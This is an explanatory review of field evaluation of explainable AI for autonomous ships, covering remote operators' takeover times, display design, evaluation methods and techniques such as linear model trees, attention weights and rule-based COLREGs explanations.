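# Field evaluation of explainable AI in autonomous ships and other safety-critical operations

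## Autonomous ships, their operators and the question of explanation

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing a person why an artificial intelligence system made a decision, such as flagging a scan, refusing a loan or turning a ship. These methods matter most for systems such as neural networks, whose inner workings are hard even for their builders to interpret. In shipping, aviation and hospital medicine, where a wrong output can kill, explanations are also meant to help the people supervising an AI system catch more of its mistakes. Laboratory work alone cannot confirm that they do, so explanations also need field evaluation, which tests them with the people who do the job, on their own task, with a live system in its working environment.

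A cargo vessel might be in open water with nobody on the bridge when another motor vessel approaches from almost dead ahead. The software aboard calculates that the two will pass too close and starts a 12-degree turn to starboard. An operator in a control room ashore sees the turn begin on a screen and has less than a minute to decide whether to stop it. That time limit is an assumption, since the time available depends on the traffic and the sea room. The example of the turn comes from a display concept that van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) designed for this kind of supervision in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*.

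A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can carry out some or all of its functions without direct human control, with or without crew aboard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the MASS Code, defines four degrees of autonomy. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists them: a ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board, and a fully autonomous ship. People still monitor fully autonomous ships, usually from a remote operations centre, a control room ashore where they supervise or steer one or more vessels. The operator is the person, aboard or ashore, who supervises the autonomous system and can take control from it. This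 transfer of control is called a takeover.

The software that started the turn is a collision-avoidance system, which detects a risk of collision and proposes or executes a manoeuvre. One of its main measures is the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance between two vessels if both continue as predicted. When the predicted CPA falls below a set minimum, the system treats the other ship as a collision risk. The right response depends on the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which set out which vessel gives way and how. In a crossing, one vessel gives way and the other "stands on", keeping its course and speed. Two motor vessels meeting head-on must both turn to starboard.

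### When a trajectory is enough

Van de Merwe and colleagues designed a display with three layers of information. The minimum layer shows the operator's own ship at the centre of a radar picture, with a line for its planned track over the next three six-minute steps, the letters "GW" to mark its intention to give way, and a panel listing its current and next actions and its speed. The second layer colours the ship on collision course red and another relevant ship orange, labels the encounter as head-on, and draws a ring around the own ship to show where it could manoeuvre. The third adds every detected target and the state of the sensors.

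The software gathers data, analyses it and then decides, but the display reverses this order and starts with the decision. The designers reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and only then needs to examine the reasons. The argument is plausible but has little support so far. The evidence comes from a workshop in which two licensed navigators talked through five traffic situations, with no ship to take over.

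The first layer may well be enough, though, for an operator with only a minute. If the display shows a ship ahead and a track that bends to starboard and passes clear, a trained navigator knows that the COLREGs call for this turn, and a sentence explaining it would add nothing. A reason becomes useful when the track is unexpected, such as a turn to port or a turn away from nothing visible. Some dangerous errors don't call for a reason. For example, if the software has missed a small fishing boat, the operator needs to see that the boat is missing from its list of targets.

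Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher and former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, distinguished explainability from transparency in the conference slides *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019). Endsley wrote that explainability is often retrospective, focused on reasons, and separate from the system's actions, whereas transparency works in real time, covers much more than reasons, and belongs in the operator's interface. For ships, transparency means showing what the system perceives, is doing and will do next, while an explanation gives the reason the system chose an action or reached an output.

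Transparency in this sense supports situation awareness, which Endsley defined in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation (level 1), understanding them (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). A planned track on a radar screen directly aids level 3. The committee also concluded that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. Explanations therefore belong before the decision, if there is time, or in a debriefing afterwards, where they improve the operator's mental model (a working idea of how the system behaves) for the next occasion.

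This is the committee's opinion, and its chapter relies heavily on Endsley's own publications, so the two are hardly independent sources. More independent evidence comes from air traffic control. *Explainability and Trust*, a presentation from the European air traffic management research programme SESAR, draws on real-time simulations with expert controllers. It concludes that the AI's decisions were often either self-explanatory or too complex to explain in real time, and that explanations mattered mainly during certification and training. According to the National Academies, some researchers go further and doubt that a hard-pressed operator can spare attention even for real-time transparency.

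Researchers do not always separate transparency from explanation. Van de Merwe and colleagues count "why it is doing it" as part of transparency. Endsley's own list of what an operator must understand includes the logic behind the system's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues treat explainable AI and automation transparency as two names for one thing. A maritime experiment on "transparency" may therefore have tested the effect of showing a trajectory, a reason or both, and readers can tell which only by looking at the screen its participants saw.

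Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) questioned whether every such system needs explaining. Their essay *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which much of the field still takes as its starting point, lists aircraft collision-avoidance systems among those that need no explanation. Such systems act without human intervention, and either their errors do little harm or they have been validated long enough to be trusted. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, when designers cannot specify everything they want from a system or list every situation in which it might fail. By that standard, a ship's collision-avoidance system still needs explaining, because nobody can list all the traffic it will meet and an operator remains on duty for the cases its designers left out.

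### Who asks why

People other than the operator also want explanations, and they want different ones. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) imagine a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. When the robot detects an obstacle on its way to one waypoint and diverts to another, its operator asks why it went there instead, and the answer is the obstacle. A nuclear inspector asks why the robot can't go to a spot right beside a waste drum. The software does a dry run of the order, finds that no permitted plan can carry it out, and reports the safety distance that prevents it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the design, but both questions apply readily to ships.

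An operator asks about one manoeuvre as it happens, and in an emergency needs a shorter answer than usual. An authority that must approve the vessel asks about whole classes of situations, most of which have never occurred, such as whether the ship could ever turn to port across the bow of an oncoming vessel. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the first kind of understanding local and the second global, and they treat the time a person has as a separate factor. For example, someone running a plant must understand quickly, while an analyst looking for discrimination in a model may have hours.

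Present methods best serve developers, who want to know which piece of data or code produced an error and what to change. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the weak foundations of explainability research, reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 53 per cent had wanted explanations for debugging, and 9 per cent mentioned compliance with regulations.

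Accident investigators, like operators, ask about a single event, but they do so months later. They need to know what the software registered, when it did so, and which alternatives it rejected. Brevity has little value to them, and a neat explanation that misstates the cause directs the inquiry to the wrong fault. They therefore need faithfulness above all, meaning the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the system's output. An operator may be able to use a less precise explanation if it arrives in time.

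### Where a result comes from

Evidence about explanations comes from four settings. In an offline test, researchers compute properties of explanations from recorded or generated data, and nobody uses the explanations to do a job. In a simulator, people respond to an artificial vessel and traffic, on anything from a desktop screen to a full replica of a ship's bridge. In a trial in the working environment, a live system runs on the water or in a hospital ward for a limited period with researchers present. In routine service after the trial, regular staff use the system on normal shifts without researchers present.

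Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations differently, by who takes part and on what task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as how few factors an explanation mentions, as a proxy for quality. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input. Application-grounded evaluation gives domain experts the real task, or part of it, and measures whether the explanations help them do it better. At this level, Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by a human colleague would have helped.

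| Setting | What runs | Level of evaluation it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Recorded or generated data | Functionally grounded |
| Simulator | Artificial vessel and traffic | Human-grounded; application-grounded if operators do their own task |
| Trial in the working environment | Live system, limited period | Application-grounded, if operators use the explanations |
| Routine service | Live system, ordinary duty | Application-grounded, if someone also measures the effect |

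The "if" in the last two rows is easy to overlook. Suppose a ferry runs autonomously for three months, avoids every collision, and stores a written reason for each manoeuvre in a log that no one opens. The operating company has learned a good deal about its collision-avoidance system but nothing about whether the reasons help an operator. If an engineer later scores the log for consistency, that is a functionally grounded evaluation, even though the data were collected at sea. Testing the explanations requires showing them to operators who are supervising the ferry and comparing what those operators do on the same display with and without explanations. The comparison also has to include occasions when the system is wrong, or it cannot show whether operators catch mistakes.

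A simulator study can therefore reveal more about an explanation than a voyage can. In a controlled experiment for his doctoral thesis, van de Merwe had 34 navigators judge prepared traffic situations and varied how much information they received about the system's reasoning. No ship moved, but the task was close to the navigators' own work. Other maritime work is at an earlier stage. In *From Sea to System*, Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025) describe a survey in which seafarers look at radar images, state what they would do, and then see an assistant's decision and the factor that weighed most in it. They published the design before they had results, and the participants do not control anything.

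### How seldom anyone asks the users

Tests with people are rare in the explainable-AI literature, though the best-known figure needs careful interpretation. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research publications, for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on the subject. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose title or abstract also mentioned people taking part in an evaluation. Three readers scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original total.

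The second search is the weak point. It looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study". The search would miss an abstract that mentioned a "user study", a very common phrase in this field, or described an experiment with twelve navigators, unless the abstract also contained one of the listed pairs. Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the filter removed, so 0.7 per cent is a lower bound and the true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues write that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of the papers would have tested anything with people.

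Reviews of narrower samples have found higher shares of papers with user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at the three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to read the papers and agreed with 88 per cent of the 25 answers they checked by hand. A 12 per cent error rate is high for estimating a share of 11 per cent, and the sample leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, found that a third of papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples chosen by the researchers. According to Suh and colleagues, the same review found that one in five papers involved users.

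So the share of papers that include a test with people is between one in a hundred and one in five, depending on how broad the counting criteria were. All three figures overstate the evidence relevant to a ship operator, because they include any test with any people. Among the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many of the 128 recruited college students, others had two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the result explainable. None of the three counts separates field evaluations from other tests.

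### Six steps from a good explanation to a safer voyage

The case for explanations as a safety measure is seldom written out in full. For an operator who supervises a vessel it has six steps:

1. The explanation is faithful. If the screen attributes the turn to the ship ahead while the software in fact reacted to a false radar echo, the operator will approve the manoeuvre for a reason that does not exist.
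2. The operator can take it in within the time available.
3. It improves understanding: the operator perceives, comprehends or projects the situation better than with the same display and no explanation.
4. Better understanding yields appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.
5. Appropriate reliance improves outcomes, such as fewer close passes and fewer needless takeovers.
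6. The gain persists in routine service.

Research effort falls off sharply after the first step, testing faithfulness. Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, five times the share that included user studies. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but never enough alone, since an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful. Offline tests can assess only this first step. Steps two to four need human participants, and a good simulator can provide the conditions for them.

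Intuition is most misleading at the fourth step. An explanation that makes operators more willing to accept the system's manoeuvres may look successful on a trust questionnaire, but it is successful only if the manoeuvres are sound. The National Academies warn that explanations can produce over-reliance even when they contain no meaningful new information. The fifth step can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, an operator may recognise a bad turn at once but have no room to correct it.

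Explanations could still be useful at sea if the second step in the chain failed. A developer who uses one to find a fault, or an authority that refuses approval because of one, makes the ship safer without an operator having to read it under pressure. These uses require the first step but not the second, which is why the findings from air traffic control point toward certification and training. Those findings do not support the claim that an explanation on the operator's screen makes the watch safer.

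No trial with an end date can complete the sixth step, because operators' habits and the system both keep changing. Operators who read every explanation in the first week, with a researcher beside them, may glance at only one in twenty by the third month. Endsley pointed out that developers may update learning software monthly, weekly or even daily, so the explanations that operators learned to interpret during a trial may soon describe a system that behaves differently.

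## What operators need to know, and how fast

Operators can take in an explanation in time only if it is short, and to keep it short, designers must know what questions operators have. Researchers have tried to identify these questions by breaking down navigators' work on the bridge and by asking people, after a simulator session with an autonomous ship, what they had missed.

### From the bridge to the control room

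In his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe broke down the work using goal-directed task analysis, which starts with what a person is trying to achieve and works down to what that person has to know. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and studied the COLREGs. Slides by van de Merwe (2023) also list procedures and traffic situations as sources. He used this material to derive goals, decisions, tasks and finally information requirements, which experts checked in workshops.

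To pass another ship safely, a navigator first decides whether it poses a risk, which requires knowing its course, its speed and the predicted closest point of approach (CPA). The navigator then decides who gives way, which requires knowing the type of encounter and whether anything, such as refuelling, limits the other ship's ability to manoeuvre.

Van de Merwe analysed both conventional collision avoidance, where the navigator steers, and supervised collision avoidance, where software does. The supervised case is harder to study on a bridge, because a navigator aboard feels the ship heel into a turn and hears the engine without having to ask about either. In the doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams for the operation of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch points out that remote operators lose such physical cues and depend more on the technology. A list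 of requirements drawn from bridge work may therefore omit information that a crew never had to look up.

The analysis produced more information than one screen can usefully show. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) sorted it in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, using a four-stage model of information processing adapted from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The layers of the display described earlier come from these stages.

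| Stage | What the software does | What the operator needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detects the surroundings | Every detected vessel with its type; the state of the sensors |
| Information analysis | Works out which vessels matter | Vessels on collision course, type of encounter, room to manoeuvre, factors behind the chosen speed |
| Decision selection | Chooses a manoeuvre | Give way or stand on, planned track, current and next action, speed |
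| Action implementation | Carries out the manoeuvre | No separate layer, because the software only executes |

The model sorts information but does not rank it, and the task analysis does not determine when each item should appear. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would overload the operator, while isolated items would not give the full picture. They compromised with the layered display, which shows the decision first and the raw inputs last.

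That order makes sense as long as the inputs are reliable. The designers built 70 traffic situations for testing and left out bad weather and technical failures to keep them manageable. So none of the situations gives an operator a reason to look first at the last layer, which shows the state of the sensors.

### What people ask for

*Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Veitch and Alsos, 2021) considers milliAmpere2, an eight-metre electric passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway, with support from a control centre ashore. The paper concludes that the ferry's operators need to know its current state and intention, where the software's control ends and their own begins, and when to intervene. People want different information depending on their background and role. Developers want to see the sensor data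 and a description of the training data, passengers want confirmation that the ferry detects and avoids other objects, and a kayaker wants to know that it has detected the kayak.

This is a design argument, not a measurement, but it shows a gap in the four stages. They describe how the software processes information, so none of them covers who has control right now. Veitch and Alsos also argue that people can use an AI system successfully without knowing its inner workings, which would make much of what developers want irrelevant to an operator.

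In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) questioned seven final-year deck-officer students who had just used a system in a full bridge simulator. Each student had at least two years at sea and was told to oversee eight ships from a remote operations centre. When a ship raised a red flag, the student went to its bridge and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre became necessary. An electronic chart showed a proposed route without an explanation. Each student completed eight scenarios, and in four of them there was a better manoeuvre than the one proposed.

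All seven students asked for a trial function that would fast-forward the traffic and show how the manoeuvre turned out. Four wanted to know which COLREGs rule the system had applied and how it had determined that the manoeuvre was correct. Three wanted to see which ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 on average, but rated their own understanding of how it built its picture of the traffic at 40. All seven thought the system should show how it built that picture.

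The students had particular trouble with a scenario in which two ships approached from starboard. They thought the system would turn to port and pass ahead of both, but the route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. Five of the seven said the reasoning became much harder to follow when more than one ship was involved. With a single ship, they could work out the reason for the route from the traffic and the COLREGs. A planned track may therefore be enough for a simple encounter but mislead a trained navigator when there are two ships to avoid.

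The requests deserve some caution because an experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance, so there was no software reasoning to reveal, and seven students were describing features they had not tried. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues later gave participants such layers of information in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2024). Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

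A conversational interface would let operators ask questions in words. A qualitative study published in 2019, with twelve marine scientists and engineers who had worked with a prototype for remote robots, produced nine recommendations about the content and style of the messages. The results of an earlier online evaluation with operators of unmanned vehicles favoured brief explanations that gave several possible reasons. Neither group had to decide within a minute whether to stop a ship's turn.

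### How long a takeover takes

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) summarize the limited evidence on timing in *Foundation models on the bridge*. They cite a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, whose first results suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) treated a conventional ship as autonomous from its captain's point of view, because it runs without the captain until a junior officer calls. They asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide what to do. The captains reported needing an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, with maximums of 10 and 30 minutes. In their most stressful call, they recalled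 needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 available.

These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already seated at a console does not have to make. Of the 37 captains in the same survey who rated their most stressful call, 27 found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's automatic alarms and messages effective, and 11 considered the alarms ineffective. An unmanned ship has no junior officer to give a handover. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch From an Autonomous Navigation System* explains that an officer who takes over from software must get all the information from the system, and may misread the system's intended actions if there is too little of it.

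In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 participants supervise either one or three simulated vessels, with either 20 or 60 seconds to act and with or without a decision support system. Each participant first took over from software that had detected a critical event, and later had to detect an event and take control without being prompted. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time, and without decision support. The experiment compared decision support with no decision support, so the benefit may have come from a recommended action rather than from any reason given for it.

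Experience made little difference to speed or performance in these studies. In the simulator experiment, neither gamers nor navigators did better, and the length of passive monitoring beforehand had only minor effects. Among the captains, Wróbel and colleagues found practically no correlation between experience and the time needed. These results do not support planning less takeover time for experienced staff.

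If an operator needs more than 20 seconds to take over but has only 20, better wording cannot help. The alarm has to come earlier, or the ship has to do something safe while the operator catches up. Christensen and colleagues propose a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set of approved options, which the operator can override at any moment. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, reached a related conclusion about remotely controlled inland vessels, where the data link to the control room could fail completely and no explanation would arrive. MARIN wants a competent operator to remain in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as holding a safe position by itself.

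### Five requirements and their tests

These findings suggest five requirements that researchers can check with operators. The thresholds are proposals, because none of the studies was designed to find one.

| Requirement | The display passes if |
|---|---|
| Content | The operator can name the next manoeuvre, the vessels it responds to and who has control, and can say whether to intervene |
| Timing | The operator can do so while there is still time to take over and for the ship to respond |
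| Length | The operator can read the first message in about three seconds |
| Availability on demand | One action brings up the rule applied, the alternatives and a fast-forward of the traffic, without covering the live picture |
| Doubtful inputs | After researchers degrade a sensor, the operator can say which vessels or areas the display may have wrong |

The timing requirement depends on the vessel. Madsen and colleagues allowed 60 seconds, so a 20-second takeover would leave at most 40 seconds to weigh the proposed manoeuvre against another. This is only a rough guide because the 60- and 20-second figures come from different vessels and tasks. A heavy ship needs a larger margin because it responds slowly.

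At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, an operator can read 12 words in three seconds. "Turning 12 degrees to starboard for ship ahead. Radar normal" fits that limit, and a fixed symbol can show who has control. Several possible reasons do not fit, even when worded briefly, so they belong in the part that the operator opens on demand, along with the fast-forward that all seven students wanted.

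The evidence for using a single confidence score to signal doubt is discouraging. *When Transparency Fails* describes a simple simulated collision-avoidance task in which participants used a highly reliable but imperfect decision aid. Some recommendations came with a single confidence measure linked to the difficulty of the situation. Participants who followed the aid kept a greater distance from other vessels, but the confidence measure did not make participants follow it more often or manoeuvre more safely. One possible reason is that a score gives operators nothing to check, unlike a warning that the radar does not cover the area astern. In the proposed test, operators therefore have to identify what may be wrong.

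### Three alarms at once

An operator supervises three vessels, and all three raise an alarm within five seconds. The first is turning to avoid a ship ahead, and the operator has four minutes to act. The second is holding its course and speed in a crossing, as the rules require, but the other vessel has failed to give way, and the operator has 60 seconds. The third has lost its radar and shows no traffic.

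The requirements for detail and speed conflict. If the display shows a full 25-word message for each of the three vessels, the operator needs about 19 seconds to read them, nearly all of the shorter window that Veitch and colleagues tested. Three 12-word messages take nine seconds to read but omit details that might show which vessel needs help first.

Ranking the vessels by the time left would send the operator to the second one first, which seems right, but it handles the third badly. Without radar, the third vessel's software may be unable to calculate a CPA or a reliable time left, so a display that sorts by calculated risk could put it at the bottom. The operator could then assume there is no traffic nearby because the screen shows none. The ranking therefore has to account for doubtful inputs, and the vessel should slow down or hold its position until someone attends to it. The operator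 also needs to know why a vessel is at the top, although a single word such as "time" or "radar" may be enough.

Detail on demand also becomes a hazard, because an operator who opens the fast-forward for the first vessel is not watching the second. The countdowns for the other vessels therefore have to stay in view. The alarms may also share a cause. If jamming disrupts satellite positioning for all three vessels, one message about the jamming is more useful than a separate, accurate message about each ship.

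The studies described here did not test simultaneous alarms. Van de Merwe and colleagues allowed only one vessel at a time to be in conflict with the operator's own ship. The students in Madsen's simulator dealt with one flagged ship at a time, and Veitch's participants handled their two events one after the other. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions, and they say that control centres now largely assign one operator to each vessel.

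Researchers could test the case safely in a simulator. The same operators would face one alarm and then three, with and without explanations, while researchers recorded which vessel they turned to first and how long the others waited. If explanations delayed help to the second vessel, the display should withhold them until the alarms were over. If operators failed with every version of the display, they would need to supervise fewer vessels.

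## How explanations of a vessel's decisions are produced

Collision-avoidance systems store network weights, costs or rules, so further software has to derive the reason given in a message such as "Turning 12 degrees to starboard for ship ahead", which is short enough for an operator to read in time. The right method depends on how the vessel decides. When a planner compares candidate routes, the costs it computes are already the reasons for its choice. A neural network that turns sensor readings straight into thruster commands computes no such costs, so researchers either train a simpler model to imitate it or build the network from parts that have a meaning of their own.

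### Imitating a docking network

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, explained a neural network that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) over about six million steps. Training rewarded it for approaching the berth and penalised it for nearing or touching an obstacle. Its nine inputs include the distance to the berth, the ship's velocities, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs set the force of three thrusters and the angle of the two that rotate. Two layers of 400 artificial neurons connect the inputs to the outputs, and the neurons' individual values mean nothing to a navigator.

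Feature attribution is one way to explain a network's output. It estimates how much each input contributed to that output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the inputs many times and record how the output changes. LIME fits a simple model to the altered cases around one decision. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players.

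LIME and SHAP both need many runs of the network for each decision. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), work in that field has found LIME too slow for real-time use. The runs use altered inputs, which may describe situations that cannot occur, such as a ship lying alongside the quay with the nearest obstacle 300 metres away. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* applied LIME, a version of SHAP and a third method, the linear model tree, to a docking network.

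Gjærum and colleagues chose the linear model tree, which is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one. They drew situations at random, paired each with the network's commands, and later added situations from simulated runs in which an early version of the tree had failed to dock the ship. An algorithm sorted these samples with yes-or-no questions about one input at a time, such as whether the berth is more than 100 metres ahead. Each chain of questions ends in a "leaf". There the algorithm fits a linear formula for each thruster command, which multiplies every input x by a weight w and adds a constant. While the network steers, the tree runs beside it, finds the leaf for the current inputs and calculates the share of each input i:

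share of input i = wᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ|wⱼxⱼ|

In an invented example, three inputs contribute 30, −10 and 10 kilonewtons to a thruster's force, and the constant adds 40, for a total of 70. The formula gives the inputs shares of 60, −20 and 20 per cent. It leaves out the constant, which supplies more than half the force, so a leaf that contains only a constant produces no explanation. An input with the value zero also gets a share of zero. When a ship lies exactly parallel to the berth, its heading error is zero and so is heading's share, even if a deviation of two degrees would sharply change the network's output.

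The shares also don't account for the questions that led to the leaf. If the ship comes within 50 metres of the quay and the tree switches to a formula for slow approach, the natural explanation for the new thrust is that the ship crossed the 50-metre line. The shares reflect that crossing only through any weight the new formula gives to distance.

The first tree had 681 leaves, and its commands differed from the network's by an average of 8 to 9 per cent of each thruster's range. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) improved on this by fixing the order of the tree's tests, with position relative to the berth first, then obstacles, then velocities. The new tree, built from recordings of the network's own dockings, had 312 leaves and an average error of 1 to 2 per cent. It is still far too large for a person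 to read as a whole, so in practice it can explain only one moment at a time.

When researchers let the first tree steer in the network's place, its path differed most from the network's in runs where the network hit the quay, a pattern the averages hide. The explanations may therefore be least reliable in the cases an operator most needs to understand. Gjærum and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the gap between tree and network is large. This is perhaps a better use of the tree than calculating the shares. The alarm would need almost no extra computation, because both models are already running.

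The later tree used eight of the inputs to explain five commands, so there are 40 shares at every step, one for each input and command. To simplify this for an operator, Gjærum and colleagues added up each input's shares across the five commands, ignoring their signs, and merged the inputs into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The result fits on a small bar chart, but without the signs the chart can't show whether the obstacle led to more thrust or less. A tall bar for velocity means that velocity had a large effect on the calculation, not that the ship is going fast. The researchers did not test the display with operators.

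### Building the reasons into the network

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, designed a system that directly outputs part of the explanation for its decisions. They tested it only in simulation. The system has two networks. The "actor" sets the rudder, and the "critic" estimates the Q-value of an action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it. The actor learns to choose actions with high estimated Q-values.

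A critic normally gives a single number for the whole situation. Yoshioka and Hashimoto built theirs as a sum, with one term for the waypoint the ship is heading for and one for every other ship nearby:

Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

Each term receives data only about its own waypoint or ship, so a low value for ship 2 means that the critic rates ship 2 as a danger. A display can colour that ship accordingly. Yoshioka and Hashimoto find the purpose of a turn by calculating each term twice, once for the chosen rudder angle and once for sailing straight on, and subtracting the second from the first. The terms that rise most show what the turn is for. In one simulated encounter, the ship turned right at 600 seconds and the collision-avoidance terms rose. When it turned left at 750 seconds, the waypoint term rose and the collision terms fell, because the ship was returning to its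 route at a slightly higher risk of collision.

This reading is plausible but indirect, because the critic scores the rudder angle that the actor sets. The two should agree after good training, but this is not guaranteed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that the interpretation may not match the system's aim. They therefore added an attention mechanism to the actor. It assigns a weight to every other ship and uses these weights to combine the ships' data.

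The attention weights always add up to one, so some ship gets attention even when none matters. In the simulation, an overtaking ship received nearly all the attention after the own ship had avoided every collision. To correct for this, Yoshioka and Hashimoto multiplied each ship's attention by the critic's value for that ship and called the product "intention". They then compared intention with the measure based on the change in Q-values. Both rose at around 600 seconds but changed differently between 200 and 500 seconds, and an operator who saw both would have had no way to choose between these two explanations of the same steering.

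The method's explanations also depend on how the designers defined danger. During training, the system lost reward when another ship entered a zone around its own, which extends 6.4 ship lengths ahead and 1.6 astern. No part of the reward refers to the COLREGs. The explanation can therefore identify the ship that prompted a turn but not the relevant rule, which students in Madsen's simulator had asked to see.

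### Turning a decision tree into sentences

Some vehicles choose between whole behaviours, such as surveying an area or avoiding an obstacle. Operators of underwater vehicles with slow, unreliable data links have to guess why a vehicle has changed its behaviour. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) proposed onshore software that would infer the reason from whatever data arrives.

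*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to explain the behaviour of two small unmanned surface vessels. During ten simulated missions, a program recorded five facts: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective had changed, and whether the vessel had found an obstacle. It also recorded which of six behaviours the vessel was carrying out. The researchers used 5,056 such records to train a decision tree to predict the behaviour from the five facts.

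The software then calculates Shapley values to find the fact that contributed most to the prediction. It stores the vessel, the behaviour, the cause and the time as a short record, for example that the vessel is in transit and has changed its path because of an obstacle. A text generator with fixed grammar rules turns the record into an English sentence. An operator can also ask what the vessel would do if one fact were different, but the answer comes from the tree, which only imitates the vessel.

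The tree predicted the behaviour correctly in about 90 per cent of the simulated cases and 99 per cent of those in a river trial. A neural network did no better in simulation and took six times as long to train. When the tree is wrong, the text generator still produces an equally fluent sentence. In one simulated mission, the vessel had already started its survey, but the tree predicted a different behaviour because of the recorded type of progress, so the software explained something the vessel was not doing. The tree had used three facts to make this prediction, but the Shapley values attributed it to only one of them.

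Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the vessel's own software uses an internal state that the listening program does not record. They also expect more data to improve accuracy, but more records of the same five facts would not help if that state is missing. If the vessel reports its current behaviour, a simple safeguard is for the explanation software to compare the report with the tree's prediction and withhold the explanation when they differ. This would not catch a correct prediction made for the wrong reason.

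A system that decides by explicit rules can be explained directly, without a second model that imitates it. In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues encoded the COLREGs for encounters between ships in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program starts from facts about two ships, such as that one is ahead of the other and on an opposite course, and infers that they are meeting head-on and must both turn. The explanation consists of the facts used to reach that conclusion, which the operator can read as a summary or a full list.

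The summary cites the rule applied to an encounter but omits the angle limit that can determine which rule applies. The COLREGs do not define how nearly ahead a ship must be for an encounter to count as head-on. El-Mihoub and colleagues normally use a limit of 10 degrees on either side of the bow, but their program classified a standard set of test encounters best with a limit between 7.25 and 8.25 degrees. A ship nine degrees off the bow falls under the head-on rule with the 10-degree limit but may fall under the crossing rule with the lower limit.

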